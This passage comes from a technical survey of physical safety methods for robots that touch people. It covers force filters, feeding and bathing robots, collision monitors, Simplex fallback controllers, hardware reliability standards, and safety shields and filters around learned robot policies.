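Dickson and colleagues tested a force filter on a soft robot arm with two air-powered segments, each about 12 centimetres long. The arm pushed against a flexible plastic sheet attached to a force gauge. The force limit was about 0.22 newtons, the weight of 23 grams. The team used the sheet's stiffness to calculate that the tip could push it back by up to 2 centimetres within this limit, and the filter enforced that maximum depth. The table gives the highest force as a percentage of the limit, calculated from the safety margins the team reported.

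| Filter setting | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200% | 121% |
| Least cautious | 95% | 91% |
| Medium | 58% | 83% |
| Most cautious | 0% | 0.4% |

All three settings kept the force below the limit. The most cautious one did so by avoiding contact almost entirely, so it would be useless for washing. With the medium setting, the real robot came much closer to the limit than the simulation predicted. Without a filter, the real force was lower than predicted because the sheet blocked the robot, an effect the simulation left out.

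The experiment also showed how the guarantee could fail. When the researchers made the filter much less cautious, the tip could cross the limit between two calculations. Making it too cautious often caused the robot to oscillate. In some tests the tip stayed within its limit, but another part of the robot, for which the filter had no limit, touched the sheet. A patient would be far harder to model than a single sheet of known position and stiffness.

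### Feeding

Most of the feeding studies examine comfort and task success in small groups of people. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) describes a trial with 11 participants and eight foods. The robot used one controller to bring the food into the mouth and switched to another to withdraw the fork when it detected a bite. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021) tested ways of planning the fork's path on six people without disabilities. Its planner treated the mouth as a rigid elliptical tube. This can help the robot avoid the lips and teeth, but the model cannot predict how hard a fork would press on a cheek because a rigid tube does not yield.

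Developers have also tested robotic feeding systems in people's homes. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) summarises work on FEAST, a system that users can adapt by speaking or typing. Its developers first consulted 21 people with disabilities, then tested it at home with two community researchers for five days. Such trials can uncover practical problems that laboratory tests would miss, but two users are too few to show that dangerous forces are rare.

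In *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Chang, Yow and colleagues (2025) limit the force without software. They attach the spoon to the robot with a 3D-printed plastic part that has a deliberate weak point. In a hard collision, the part snaps and the spoon comes loose. The team aimed for a breaking force of 65 newtons, ISO's limit for the face. The part also had to withstand at least 25 newtons so that it would not break during normal use. They set this minimum by multiplying the force needed to scoop uncooked black beans by 2.5.

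In drop tests, four versions of the part broke at about 45 to 76 newtons. A deeper slot lowered the breaking force and thicker walls raised it. The team chose a version with a measured breaking force of 65.0 newtons, but this figure comes from the one part out of three that survived a drop from 4.4 centimetres. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the true breaking force is slightly higher, which puts it just above the limit. A version that breaks at 45 or 53 newtons would leave some margin and still be strong enough for the beans.

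The limit may also be too high. It applies to blunt contact with the outside of the face, whereas a spoon can press its edge against the gums or the palate. Chang and colleagues designed the part for sudden impacts and left out slow pressing, which is the likelier danger if a robot keeps pushing after the spoon has met resistance. They tested the part only on a bench. The part would make a good final safeguard, but everyday feeding needs a much lower force limit in the controller.

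### Washing

Madan and colleagues tried their system on eight people without visible mobility limitations. A robot arm with touch sensors along its length wiped their limbs as they lay in bed. An overhead camera recorded each person's posture so that the software could simulate their body. When someone complained, the arm withdrew, and the software tried new rankings of the limits on the simulated body before the arm touched the person again. Seven of the eight preferred this to a simpler method that prioritized whichever limit the robot was exceeding most. They also rated it higher for comfort and perceived safety. One participant said that both methods got stuck at first, but that the new one did well on its second attempt.

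Preferring one method to another does not show that either kept the forces low enough. The participants could also speak up and move away, which many people who need a bed bath cannot do.

*High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues, 2026) first measured the pressure three clinicians applied as they wiped six healthy volunteers aged 22 to 31. The clinicians wore gloves with 65 pressure sensors each. When they used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand that steadied the body, not the one that wiped. A robot with two arms would therefore need different force limits for each arm. During gentle washing, the force on a sensor was often below 0.04 newtons, too weak to distinguish from noise, so a robot with these sensors could not verify a force limit below that.

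The team then had a robot arm with a soft hand repeat a back wash on a mannequin, at one-twentieth of the clinician's speed. When the robot only replayed the movement, it often lost contact or pressed too hard, and the mannequin shook. The team had planned the movement on a simulated body whose shape did not quite match the mannequin's. With feedback from the sensors, the robot moved its hand inwards until the total pressure matched the clinician's, and backed off if the pressure was too high. This reduced the excess pressure, but the arm oscillated until the team allowed some tolerance around the target.

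The feedback also caused a new failure. Friction sometimes curled the soft fingers so the hand could not reach the target pressure however far it moved, and the controller kept driving the arm further into the mannequin. The team added a time limit after which the robot stops trying to reach the target. A separate depth limit would also help because it does not depend on the pressure sensors. In general, a minimum force should never override a maximum force or depth.

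Even when the total pressure is right, it may be concentrated under one fingertip, and the sensors cannot distinguish pressure into the skin from friction along it. Lakshmipathy and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for people, mainly because the volunteers moved a great deal during washing and no existing method can track a person's posture and body shape quickly enough for the robot to respond.

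Simulation could allow more tests without risk to patients, but the simulated person has to respond to touch. According to *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026), existing tests often use a rigid body or one that replays recorded movements. These bodies' skin does not dent and their arms do not give way, so the simulated forces can be badly wrong. The paper's benchmark adds both effects for touching, scrubbing and pushing during a bath. Its simulated person yields passively, so it models a limp arm reasonably well but not a patient who flinches or grabs the robot.

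## Monitors that watch the robot while it runs

Proofs and safety filters depend on assumptions that can prove false during a shift. A worker's hand may move faster than 1.6 metres per second, or the gripper may pick up a heavier bracket than the model allows for. A runtime monitor checks what is happening against a specification while the robot operates, and triggers a response when the two don't match.

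A monitor can work without prediction, so it can detect events that nobody modelled, but often only after they have begun. A proof before execution, like the one in Thumm and colleagues' SARA shield, requires predicting everything that could follow from a movement before the arm makes it. A safety filter corrects individual commands.

### A simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control of the robot between a controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe and a simple, trusted one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the architecture to try out new, complex controllers on machines where a failure would be dangerous.

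Suppose a learned controller carries a bracket towards a fixture on the assembly bench at 0.5 metres per second, and the reserve controller can only brake. The monitor has to switch controllers before the distance to the fixture falls below

d = v · t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, a is the braking and t is the longest possible delay before braking starts. With a delay of 20 milliseconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, d is 3.5 centimetres. The engineers do not need to understand the learned controller at all. They do need to know that the monitor measures the distance correctly, that the switch works, and that the reserve controller can rescue the robot from every state in which it takes over.

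The last premise also determines how much freedom the learned controller has. If the engineers can prove braking of only 2 metres per second squared, the monitor must step in at about 7 centimetres, even if the real arm could brake much later. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main weakness of Simplex. Its remedy, developed for mobile robots, is to prepare several reserve controllers and switch between them depending on the situation. Safety filters avoid the abrupt change of controller, but they must solve an optimisation problem while the robot runs and can make it chatter, meaning that the corrections alternate rapidly.

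Needless takeovers are a nuisance in any version of Simplex. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant, Neural Simplex, in which the complex controller receives some information from the trusted one so that it triggers fewer of them.

### What the sensors can miss

Monitors for robot arms mostly watch four quantities, and each type of sensor has its own blind spots.

| Quantity | Usual sensors | What they can miss |
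|---|---|---|
| Distance to a person | Laser scanners, light curtains, cameras | A hand hidden behind the arm |
| Speed | Position sensors in the joints | The person's own movement |
| Outside force | Joint torque sensors, motor current | A light touch |
| Touch | Pressure-sensitive skin | Contact with an uncovered tool |

Distance sensors on the arm can see past some obstructions, but the arm's movement interferes with their readings. *AuraSense* (2021) tested a system that detects nearby objects over the arm's whole surface. It was right 96.7 per cent of the time when the moving arm approached a stationary object, and 83.9 per cent when both were moving, which is the normal case beside a worker.

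### Inferring contact from motor effort

An arm can detect a push without any sensor at the point of contact. The software calculates the torque that each joint's movement should require and compares it with the torque the motor supplies. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, give the basic equation, which leaves out friction:

τ_ext = M(q) · q̈ + C(q, q̇) · q̇ + g(q) − τ_m

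The first three terms are the torques needed to accelerate the arm, balance effects such as centrifugal force, and hold the arm up against gravity. τ_m is the motor torque, and τ_ext is the remaining torque, which must come from outside the robot.

The equation is hard to use directly because it needs the joint accelerations, q̈, and most arms measure only positions. Calculating an acceleration from positions a millisecond apart magnifies every error. A single reading that is wrong by a hundred-thousandth of a radian looks like an acceleration of at least 10 radians per second squared.

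Haddadin and colleagues therefore track the arm's momentum, which depends on speed and not on acceleration. Their method produces a signal r that follows the outside torque with a short delay:

dr/dt = K · (τ_ext − r)

If someone pushes steadily, r rises towards the true external torque, τ_ext, as τ_ext · (1 − e^(−Kt)). With K at 50 per second and an alarm threshold of 5 newton-metres, a push of 10 newton-metres triggers the alarm after 14 milliseconds, and a push of 6 newton-metres triggers it after 36 milliseconds. A push of 4 newton-metres never triggers it. A larger K shortens the delay but lets through more noise.

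Haddadin and colleagues set the threshold by running the robot without contact, recording the highest value of r and adding a margin. This keeps false alarms rare, but the monitor misses light contacts and detects soft ones late. A second signal that responds only to rapid changes can detect hard impacts sooner, but it does not detect slow pressing, so a robot beside a person needs both signals.

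The pattern of torques also helps to locate the contact. A push on the third link of an arm changes the torques at the first three joints only. The location matters for the response because an arm that retreats without this information may push harder.

### Too late for the first blow

Detecting a collision takes from a few milliseconds to about a tenth of a second, and the robot then still has to brake. In *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023), a robot with several arms joined to one platform detected collisions with a soft traffic cone after 9 to 58 milliseconds. A mobile robot in *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) needed 105 milliseconds.

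Crash tests show why this is too slow for a hard impact. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, drove a 14-kilogram arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at up to 2 metres per second. At the top speed, the force peak lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the torque in the joint they recorded began to rise only when the peak was practically over. The injury measures did not change even when they triggered the reaction with an acceleration sensor at the point of impact, which is about as fast as detection can be.

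The arm's motors were too weak to stop it in time. The arm had a reflected mass of about 4 kilograms, so stopping it from 2 metres per second within 10 milliseconds would take an average force of 800 newtons. It was built to carry about 14 kilograms, which weigh less than 140 newtons.

Reacting after contact can still prevent most of the pressing that follows. Suppose the gripper meets a trapped hand while its target position continues downwards at 250 millimetres per second, and the controller has a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. If the robot reacts within 100 milliseconds, the target has moved another 2.5 centimetres and the force has grown by about 50 newtons. After a full second without a reaction, the force would have grown by 500 newtons, if the motors were strong enough.

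Soft skin can give the robot time to reduce the first peak in force. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* reports 2,250 collisions between three robots and a measuring device, with and without air-filled pads that trigger a stop when pressed. At 0.3 metres per second, a pad that can compress by 16 millimetres takes about 50 milliseconds to flatten, and the arm can begin braking during that time. The table gives the average change in peak force from adding pads to one of the robots, a UR10e.

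| Pad | Device free to move | Device fixed in place |
|---|---|---|
| Padding only | −40% | −6% |
| Padding, sensor triggers the recommended stop | −39% | −10% |
| Padding, sensor triggers the emergency stop | Not tested | −56% |

Only the padding helped when the device could move away. When the device was fixed, the type of stop accounted for most of the difference, although the robot reacted equally fast in both cases. But the emergency stop locked the joints, so the arm stayed pressed against the device instead of bouncing off. The remaining force was below the 140-newton limit for a hand, but a hand would still have been pinned.

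A slow reaction isn't always dangerous. In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the robot tolerated more pressure on its skin when the part in contact was moving slowly or had little mass behind it. The longest reaction took 0.29 seconds, but the estimated force averaged only 60 newtons in collisions where the robot took more than 0.2 seconds to react.

### Deliberate touch or collision

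A worker who pulls on the gripper to guide it produces an external torque, just as a collision does. If the monitor treats every touch as an accident, nobody can guide the arm by hand. Touch can also make the robot safer. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a person briefly pushed an arm to steer it around an obstacle that its camera could not see. One push was too strong and sent the arm on an unnecessary detour, which the person corrected with another push.

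A simple way to tell a deliberate pull from a collision is by how quickly the torque changes, since pulls are usually more gradual. *A Virtual Sensor for Collision Detection and Distinction with Conventional Industrial Robots* uses two torque signals, one of which stays below its threshold when a worker deliberately drags the arm. The rule is less reliable for a slow squeeze, which can resemble a deliberate pull.

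In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks. Every 20 milliseconds, the first detects whether a person is touching the arm, and the second classifies the touch as intentional or accidental. If the touch is intentional and at the gripper, the arm yields. If it is accidental, the arm moves away until it is about 40 centimetres from the person.

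The training data came from one person. For that person, the first network was right in 94 per cent of samples and the second in 89 per cent. For four new people, the figures fell to 89 and 82 per cent. The second network labelled between 27 and 34 per cent of the samples from accidental contacts with the new people as intentional, depending on how one reads the published table. This error could make the arm yield to a push when it should retreat. The opposite error makes it retreat from a worker who is trying to guide it, which is annoying but usually less dangerous.

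These figures are for individual samples, including those from the first moments of a touch, when the networks have little data. The error rate for whole contacts may be lower, but collecting more samples takes time. In one demonstration, the robot took up to a second to recognise an intentional touch.

Realistic training data are also hard to get, because researchers cannot ethically arrange real accidents. For the dataset in *LiHRA* (2025), an actor pretended that the robot had hit them by accident. Someone who expects a blow may tense up or move differently from someone who doesn't, so a monitor that recognises acted collisions may be less accurate with real ones.

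### A monitor with machine-checked decisions

After measuring distance, speed and force, a monitor has to choose a response. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) implements this step in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Its monitor assigns one of four risk levels, then chooses one of four responses.

| Risk level | Typical trigger | Permitted responses | Chosen response |
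|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody within the warning distance | All four | Continue |
| Warning | A person within the warning distance, or the robot too fast | Slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Slow down |
| Danger | A person within the stopping distance, or too much force | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | An emergency signal | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

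The monitor first sets the risk level from the distance to the worker, then raises it if the speed, the force or an emergency signal requires it. These additional checks can never lower the level. For example, if the worker is far away but the gripper measures too much force, the level rises from safe to danger.

Rashid proves three main theorems. The chosen response is always one that the policy permits. The robot continues without restriction only if the risk level is safe. The third theorem states that the monitor never intervenes more strongly than necessary:

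severity(chosen response) ≤ severity(a) for every permitted response a

The severity runs from 0 for continuing to 3 for an emergency stop. A reader could check all this by hand in the table, since there are only four levels and four responses. The benefit of Lean is that the definitions in the proofs are also the program that runs, so no programmer can introduce a mistake by translating a proven design into separate code. Rashid also ran the monitor on seven example situations covering all four levels, and it gave the expected responses.

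The theorems do not guarantee that the sensors are accurate or that the thresholds are safe. If a scanner reports a distance of 2 metres when the worker's hand is 5 centimetres away, the monitor lets the robot continue, as specified. The theorems hold for every threshold setting, so a monitor with a stopping distance of 1 millimetre also satisfies them. Rashid leaves the thresholds to whoever installs the system, and has not yet connected the monitor to a real robot.

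The theorems also do not show that the prescribed response suits the situation. Excessive force triggers a protective stop, which can leave a hand pinned under the gripper. "Least restrictive" means only the mildest permitted response of the four, none of which moves the arm away. The policy also permits an emergency stop at every risk level, which would be a mistake for a humanoid that falls when its power goes off. A designer could add a retreat or a controlled sitting movement, but would then have to rank its severity against that of a stop, and that ranking depends on the situation and cannot be settled by proof.

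### How reliable the hardware has to be

Even a monitor with correct logic can't protect people if its scanner fails or if the switch that carries out its decisions fails. ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions in five performance levels, from a to e, each corresponding to a range of average rates of dangerous failure. Level a allows up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, level d fewer than one in a million, and level e fewer than one in ten million.

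A failure counts as dangerous if the safety function would no longer work when needed, for example if a scanner keeps reporting an empty room after someone has walked in. A fault that stops the robot is inconvenient but safe. At the highest failure rate that level d allows, a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year would have one dangerous failure every 250 years on average, and a thousand such robots would have four a year. A dangerous failure would injure someone only if they were in the robot's way before anybody noticed the fault.

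Engineers estimate these rates from the number of independent channels, the share of faults that the system detects by itself, and test data on the components. The air-filled pads on the UR10e, for example, hold a slight overpressure, so a leak lowers the pressure and stops the robot. The pads also send their signal through two separate channels.

A camera with learned recognition does not fit this scheme well, because its software can fail to recognise a hand in a glove the colour of the bench even when the lens, chip and cable all work. The rate of such errors depends on clothing, lighting and what workers are doing, and component tests do not measure it.

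The required rates are also far below the usual error rates in image recognition. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If a person is constantly in view and the software misses them in 0.1 per cent of images, it makes 108 errors an hour. A single missed image hardly matters, but a hand can travel 16 centimetres in the time the camera takes three images. If the errors were independent, three misses in a row would occur about once in 9,000 hours, which is roughly a hundred times too often for level d.

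The errors are not independent. A glove that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next, and a second camera running the same software may fail too. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that copies of a learned component can share the same faults, which is why engineers prefer to combine different methods or sensors. In one cautious arrangement, a conventional scanner enforces the minimum distance and the camera can only slow the robot. The arm therefore cannot move faster when the camera recognises that a body part is a forearm and not a face.

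### Stopping for no reason

Even a very low error rate can cause many false alarms if a monitor checks often. Suppose the arm on the assembly bench checks for contact a thousand times a second, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. An eight-hour shift contains 28.8 million checks, so the arm stops about 29 times when nothing has touched it. If real contact occurs once a shift, 29 of every 30 stops are false. If each stop lasts a minute, the false ones take up almost half an hour of the shift.

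A common remedy is to wait for several suspicious readings in a row, as the contact detector in *TATIC* (2026) does. If errors were independent, requiring two would reduce the false alarms in the example to about one in 35,000 shifts and delay the alarm by one millisecond. This works well against electrical noise but not against an error in the model. If the arm holds a bracket 80 centimetres from a joint, and the bracket weighs a kilogram more than the software assumes, the extra weight adds almost 8 newton-metres of torque. That exceeds a threshold of 5 newton-metres for as long as the arm holds the bracket, so the alarm continues however many readings the monitor waits for.

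People who work with such a robot have reasons to get rid of the alarms. They may raise the threshold until the stops cease, which also hides light contacts, or restart the arm each time without checking the cause. They may also cover or bypass the sensor, which the failure rate on its data sheet does not include. A scanner at level d fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, but a worker who bypasses it for one shift a year leaves the arm unprotected for 8 of every 4,000 hours.

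False alarms can do harm even when the robot stops safely, because they give people a reason to bypass the monitor. A better monitor uses a milder response when the evidence is weak, such as slowing the robot while it waits for further readings. This adds a delay of a few seconds at most, so people have less reason to bypass the monitor. It only helps if moving slowly is safe in that situation, which it may not be when a sharp tool is close to a hand.

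### Monitors that estimate their own uncertainty

Some monitors calculate a confidence level for each decision and trigger a cautious response when it is low. This is useful when the possible responses conflict. A robot that has hit someone should usually back away, but if it has clamped a hand between two of its links, the joint between them has to open. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), neural networks correctly identified 80 per cent of clampings and 85 per cent of collisions.

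*Quantifying Uncertainties of Contact Classifications in a Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) examines what happens when such a network mistakes a clamping for a collision. When the robot acted on any answer with at least 50 per cent confidence, 15 per cent of these mistakes led to one type of wrong reaction. Requiring 99 per cent confidence reduced this to 3 per cent, because the robot used a fallback reaction in 77 per cent of cases. In the other 23 per cent, the network was apparently wrong with at least 99 per cent confidence. The confidence score was therefore useful, but it was a poor estimate of how often the network was right.

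Pagliarani and colleagues recommend checking confidence estimates against observed results. The software predicts a lower bound, L_α(a), on the smallest safety margin during action a. The true smallest margin should fall below this bound in at most a fraction α of validation trials. The robot may carry out the action only if L_α(a) is above zero, and otherwise uses a fallback.

With α at 1 per cent and 400 handovers a shift, the true margin could fall below the bound four times a shift. Not all of these handovers would exceed the force limit, because a margin can be smaller than predicted and still be positive. Even so, one such shortfall every two hours is far above the failure rates of certified hardware. A smaller α makes shortfalls rarer, but it needs many more trials to confirm and makes the robot use its fallback more often.

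The rate is also an average over the trials. A monitor can meet it overall while failing much more often for left-handed workers or people in bulky sleeves, if these groups made up a small part of the trials. The robot's choices can also raise the rate. If it compares many possible movements and picks the one with the highest predicted margin, it will tend to pick movements whose margin is overestimated. Engineers therefore have to test the movements the robot chooses when it relies on the monitor, and repeat the trials when the controller changes.

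## Robots whose movements are learned

Suppose the company that runs the assembly bench replaces the arm's program with a neural network. A person first steers the arm by remote control through a few hundred handovers, and the network learns to produce similar movements from camera images. The limits stay the same, because the worker's hand tolerates no more force than before. But nobody has written down where the gripper will go, so engineers no longer have a path to check.

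### What changes when a policy is learned

Roboticists call this copying of demonstrations imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the robot instead tries out actions, usually in simulation, and a program rewards those that achieve the goal. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "hand me a bracket", into motion. Developers train most VLAs by imitation, starting from a network that has already learned from text and images. All these methods produce a policy of the form

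a ~ π_θ(a | s)

where s is what the robot senses, together with any instruction, and θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The symbol ~ means that the software draws the action a from a range of likely ones, so the same images can lead to different movements.

A computer can check every state of a fixed programme, but a learned policy can react differently to every image, and a new glove or a moved lamp changes the image. The policy can also change quickly. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that one of Google DeepMind's VLAs adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Such an update changes θ, so earlier tests were of a policy the robot no longer uses.

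Training data contain few examples of the situations where safety matters most. People rarely hit anyone while demonstrating a task, and *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* notes that recordings of failures and near misses during contact are scarce. A policy may therefore be trained on thousands of good handovers but no example of what to do when a second hand appears under the gripper.

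Most learned policies for contact tasks output a target, such as a pose or a force, so engineers can insert a safety filter between the policy and the conventional software that calculates the torques.

### Penalties and limits during training

The simplest way to make a policy safer is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it does something dangerous:

r = r_task − λ · c

The variable c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose a short cut past the worker's hand saves time worth 1 point, and λ is 100. Taking the short cut then raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a collision is below 1 per cent. A larger λ lowers that threshold, but it can also teach the robot to stay away from the bench altogether.

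Constrained training avoids setting a price on collisions. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected number of collisions stays below a limit d:

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

However, this limits only an average. If d is set to one collision per 10,000 handovers, an arm that makes 400 handovers a shift could hit someone once every 25 shifts and still satisfy the constraint. The limit on the average also holds only in conditions like those in training. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intervention-Robust VLA* that such methods impose no hard limit once the robot meets a situation outside its training scenarios, and that differences between simulation and reality may weaken these methods further.

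Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and they found only limited evidence for methods that build safety into the policy itself. Still, training can teach the robot to choose a wide path from the start, which a last-moment correction cannot do.

### A shield during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with more or less random movements, so it is unsuitable for a real robot beside a person unless something else prevents collisions. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) addressed this with a shield, a separate program that checks the policy's actions during and after training.

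Their policy chose a new target for an arm's six joints every 200 milliseconds. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield checked whether the arm could continue and still stop before a person moving at up to 2 metres per second could reach it. If it could not, the arm braked along its planned path. The same group later developed SARA shield, which works on this principle but also permits contact below an energy limit.

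The simulation replayed a recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench, so no real people took part. It shifted the recording by up to 20 centimetres in position and one second in time so that the policy could not memorise it. In one task the arm had to reach random targets, and in the other the person blocked the shortest path.

| Task | Shield | Dangerous collisions | Reaching the target |
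|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | No | About 20% of episodes | About 65% by the end of training |
| Random targets | Yes | None | About 65% by the end of training |
| Person in the way | No | Almost every episode at first, about 25% later | The policy never learned to go round the person |
| Person in the way | Yes | None | The policy learned to go round the person |

The shield probably helped with the second task because a collision ended the episode. An unshielded arm that hit the person could not explore any further in that episode, whereas a shielded arm stopped and could try something else. Thumm and Althoff also gave the unshielded policy a large penalty for collisions, but this did not improve its training.

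With random targets, about 10 per cent of the shielded episodes ended when the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, which is safe by the shield's definition. Another 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way to the target.

The result is strong evidence that a shield can make training possible, but weaker evidence about work beside people. All the human movement came from a single recording, and the recorded person could not react to the robot. The reward also contained no penalty for triggering the shield. Being stopped only delayed the robot, so training did little to make the policy itself cautious, and the policy might be dangerous if someone removed the shield or loosened its limits.

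### A filter around a finished policy

Few companies will retrain a large vision-language-action model (VLA) for every workbench, so much of the recent work adds a safety filter to an existing policy. But when the filter makes an arm swerve around a hand, the arm ends up in a position that no demonstrator showed it, and the policy's output becomes unreliable.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this by intervening only to brake. They used diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of actions over several steps. Their software joins the sequence into one smooth trajectory, then slows or stops the arm along it whenever the reachable sets of arm and person require this. They also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so the network receives the same input from a stopped arm as from a moving arm in the same posture.

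The methods were compared in simulation, with a ball moving across the table in place of a person. The results table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which the robot completed each task.

| Method | Lift a block | Move a can | Fit a square nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
| Filter that steers away (control barrier function) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Braking, one action at a time | 94 | 33 | 4 | 44 |
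| Braking along the whole sequence | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |

Both braking methods in the table allow gentle contact. A stricter version of the last one, which stops before any contact, averaged 69 per cent.

Römer and colleagues conclude that braking preserves the policy's skill, despite a drop from 91 to 72 per cent. Another unsafe variant, apparently their own software with the check switched off, averaged 70 per cent. If that is what the variant was, braking would explain almost none of the drop, and the loss would come from converting the policy's actions into trajectories.

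Another barrier function filter had a better result. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added one to a VLA called π0.5 and tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks with obstacles. The share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent, and the robot also completed more tasks. The filter may have helped more here because π0.5 alone collided in about three runs out of four, which left a lot of room for improvement. The filtered robot still collided in about one run in eleven, presumably because one of the barrier function's assumptions was false in those runs, for example that the camera data showed every obstacle correctly.

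Real people took part in some of these experiments. Römer and colleagues' robot took blocks from a moving hand, put a fork with food into a person's mouth, and sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. They report a 37 per cent advantage in task success over filters that steer away. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real arm while a person interfered with its work. The trials show that the filters run fast enough on real hardware, but are too small to establish how often a robot would hurt someone.

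### Why a filtered policy stalls

Suppose a learned policy moves the gripper towards a tray at 0.2 metres per second, and the worker's forearm lies between them. A barrier filter limits the gripper's approach speed to a · h, where h is the clearance between the gripper and the forearm. If a is 2 per second, the gripper can approach at 0.2 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away, 0.1 at 5 centimetres and 0.02 at 1 centimetre. It keeps getting closer to the forearm, but more and more slowly, and never gets past it.

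The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the limit, so it does not steer the gripper around the arm. If the policy's command includes no sideways movement, the filter adds none. The camera image hardly changes, so the policy outputs the same command again, and the robot is stuck until the worker moves.

A braking filter stalls because it never leaves the planned path. This is acceptable when the obstacle is a hand that will soon withdraw, but Huang and colleagues object that it fails when the robot must go around an obstacle to finish the task.

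A policy that often proposes unsafe movements may also make the robot stop and start repeatedly during its task. If the policy makes five decisions a second and the filter rejects one in twenty, the arm brakes every four seconds on average. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a hesitating robot is hard to interpret, because the pause could mean the robot is being cautious, giving way, replanning or failing. A worker who thinks the robot is giving way may reach in just as the arm starts again.

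*Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a system that handles avoiding people separately from recovering from unfamiliar situations. When proximity sensors on the robot's arm detect an approaching person, a controller steers the arm away. A second mechanism measures how much the current situation differs from those the policy was trained on and guides the robot back towards similar ones. Each mechanism can act without the other, so the robot can recover even when nobody is near.

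### Preparing a policy for its filter

Training and filtering can also complement each other. Huang and colleagues leave safety to the filter and use training to keep the robot competent after the filter intervenes. They vary the demonstrations without collecting more of them. The demonstrator takes the best route to the target in some and curves in from the left or right in others. If the hazards are known beforehand, the demonstrator can steer around real obstacles instead.

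They support this with a short proof. Let p₀ describe how often each situation occurs in ordinary demonstrations, p_v the same for varied ones, and p_S the same for a robot with an active filter. If a share β of the demonstrations is varied, the distance D between the training data and the filtered robot's situations satisfies

D(p_new, p_S) ≤ (1 − β) · D(p₀, p_S) + β · D(p_v, p_S)

If the varied demonstrations are closer to p_S than the ordinary ones, including any number of them brings the training data closer to p_S. The inequality is correct, but nobody can check its premise in advance, because p_S depends on the policy, the filter and the surroundings. Retraining the policy also changes p_S, which the proof treats as fixed.

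The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the proof. On a real Franka arm with obstacles in its path, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 0 per cent with ordinary training to as much as 90 per cent with varied demonstrations. The obstacles were objects, so the experiments did not test the method with a person who moves in response to the robot.

### Rules that force and distance do not capture

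A robot can respect every limit on force and distance and still hand someone a pair of scissors blades first, reach across a person's face to fetch a cup, or put hot tea down beside a toddler. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use the term "semantic safety" for common-sense rules against actions like these. Such rules depend on what things are and are hard to list in full.

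Some safety rules become geometric limits once the robot has recognised the objects. "Scissors handle first" becomes a limit on the angle between the blades and the person. "Do not reach across a face" becomes a forbidden region in front of the eyes, although a feeding robot needs an exception. "No hot cup near a child" is harder to specify because, although an engineer can set a distance of 1 metre, the robot also has to judge whether the cup is hot and whether a short person at the table is a child.

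Developers use language models in two ways here. The first is to evaluate proposed instructions. Developers give the model an image, a description of the situation and an instruction, and the model classifies the instruction as undesirable or not. They can also include a list of written rules, called a constitution, and have the model check whether the instruction breaks any of them.

The second way is to have the model write the rules. Sermanet and colleagues started with photographs of homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited the photograph to show it. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. Another procedure searched for cases where a rule gives the wrong answer and amended the rule. For example, a ban on injuring people would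 also forbid life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

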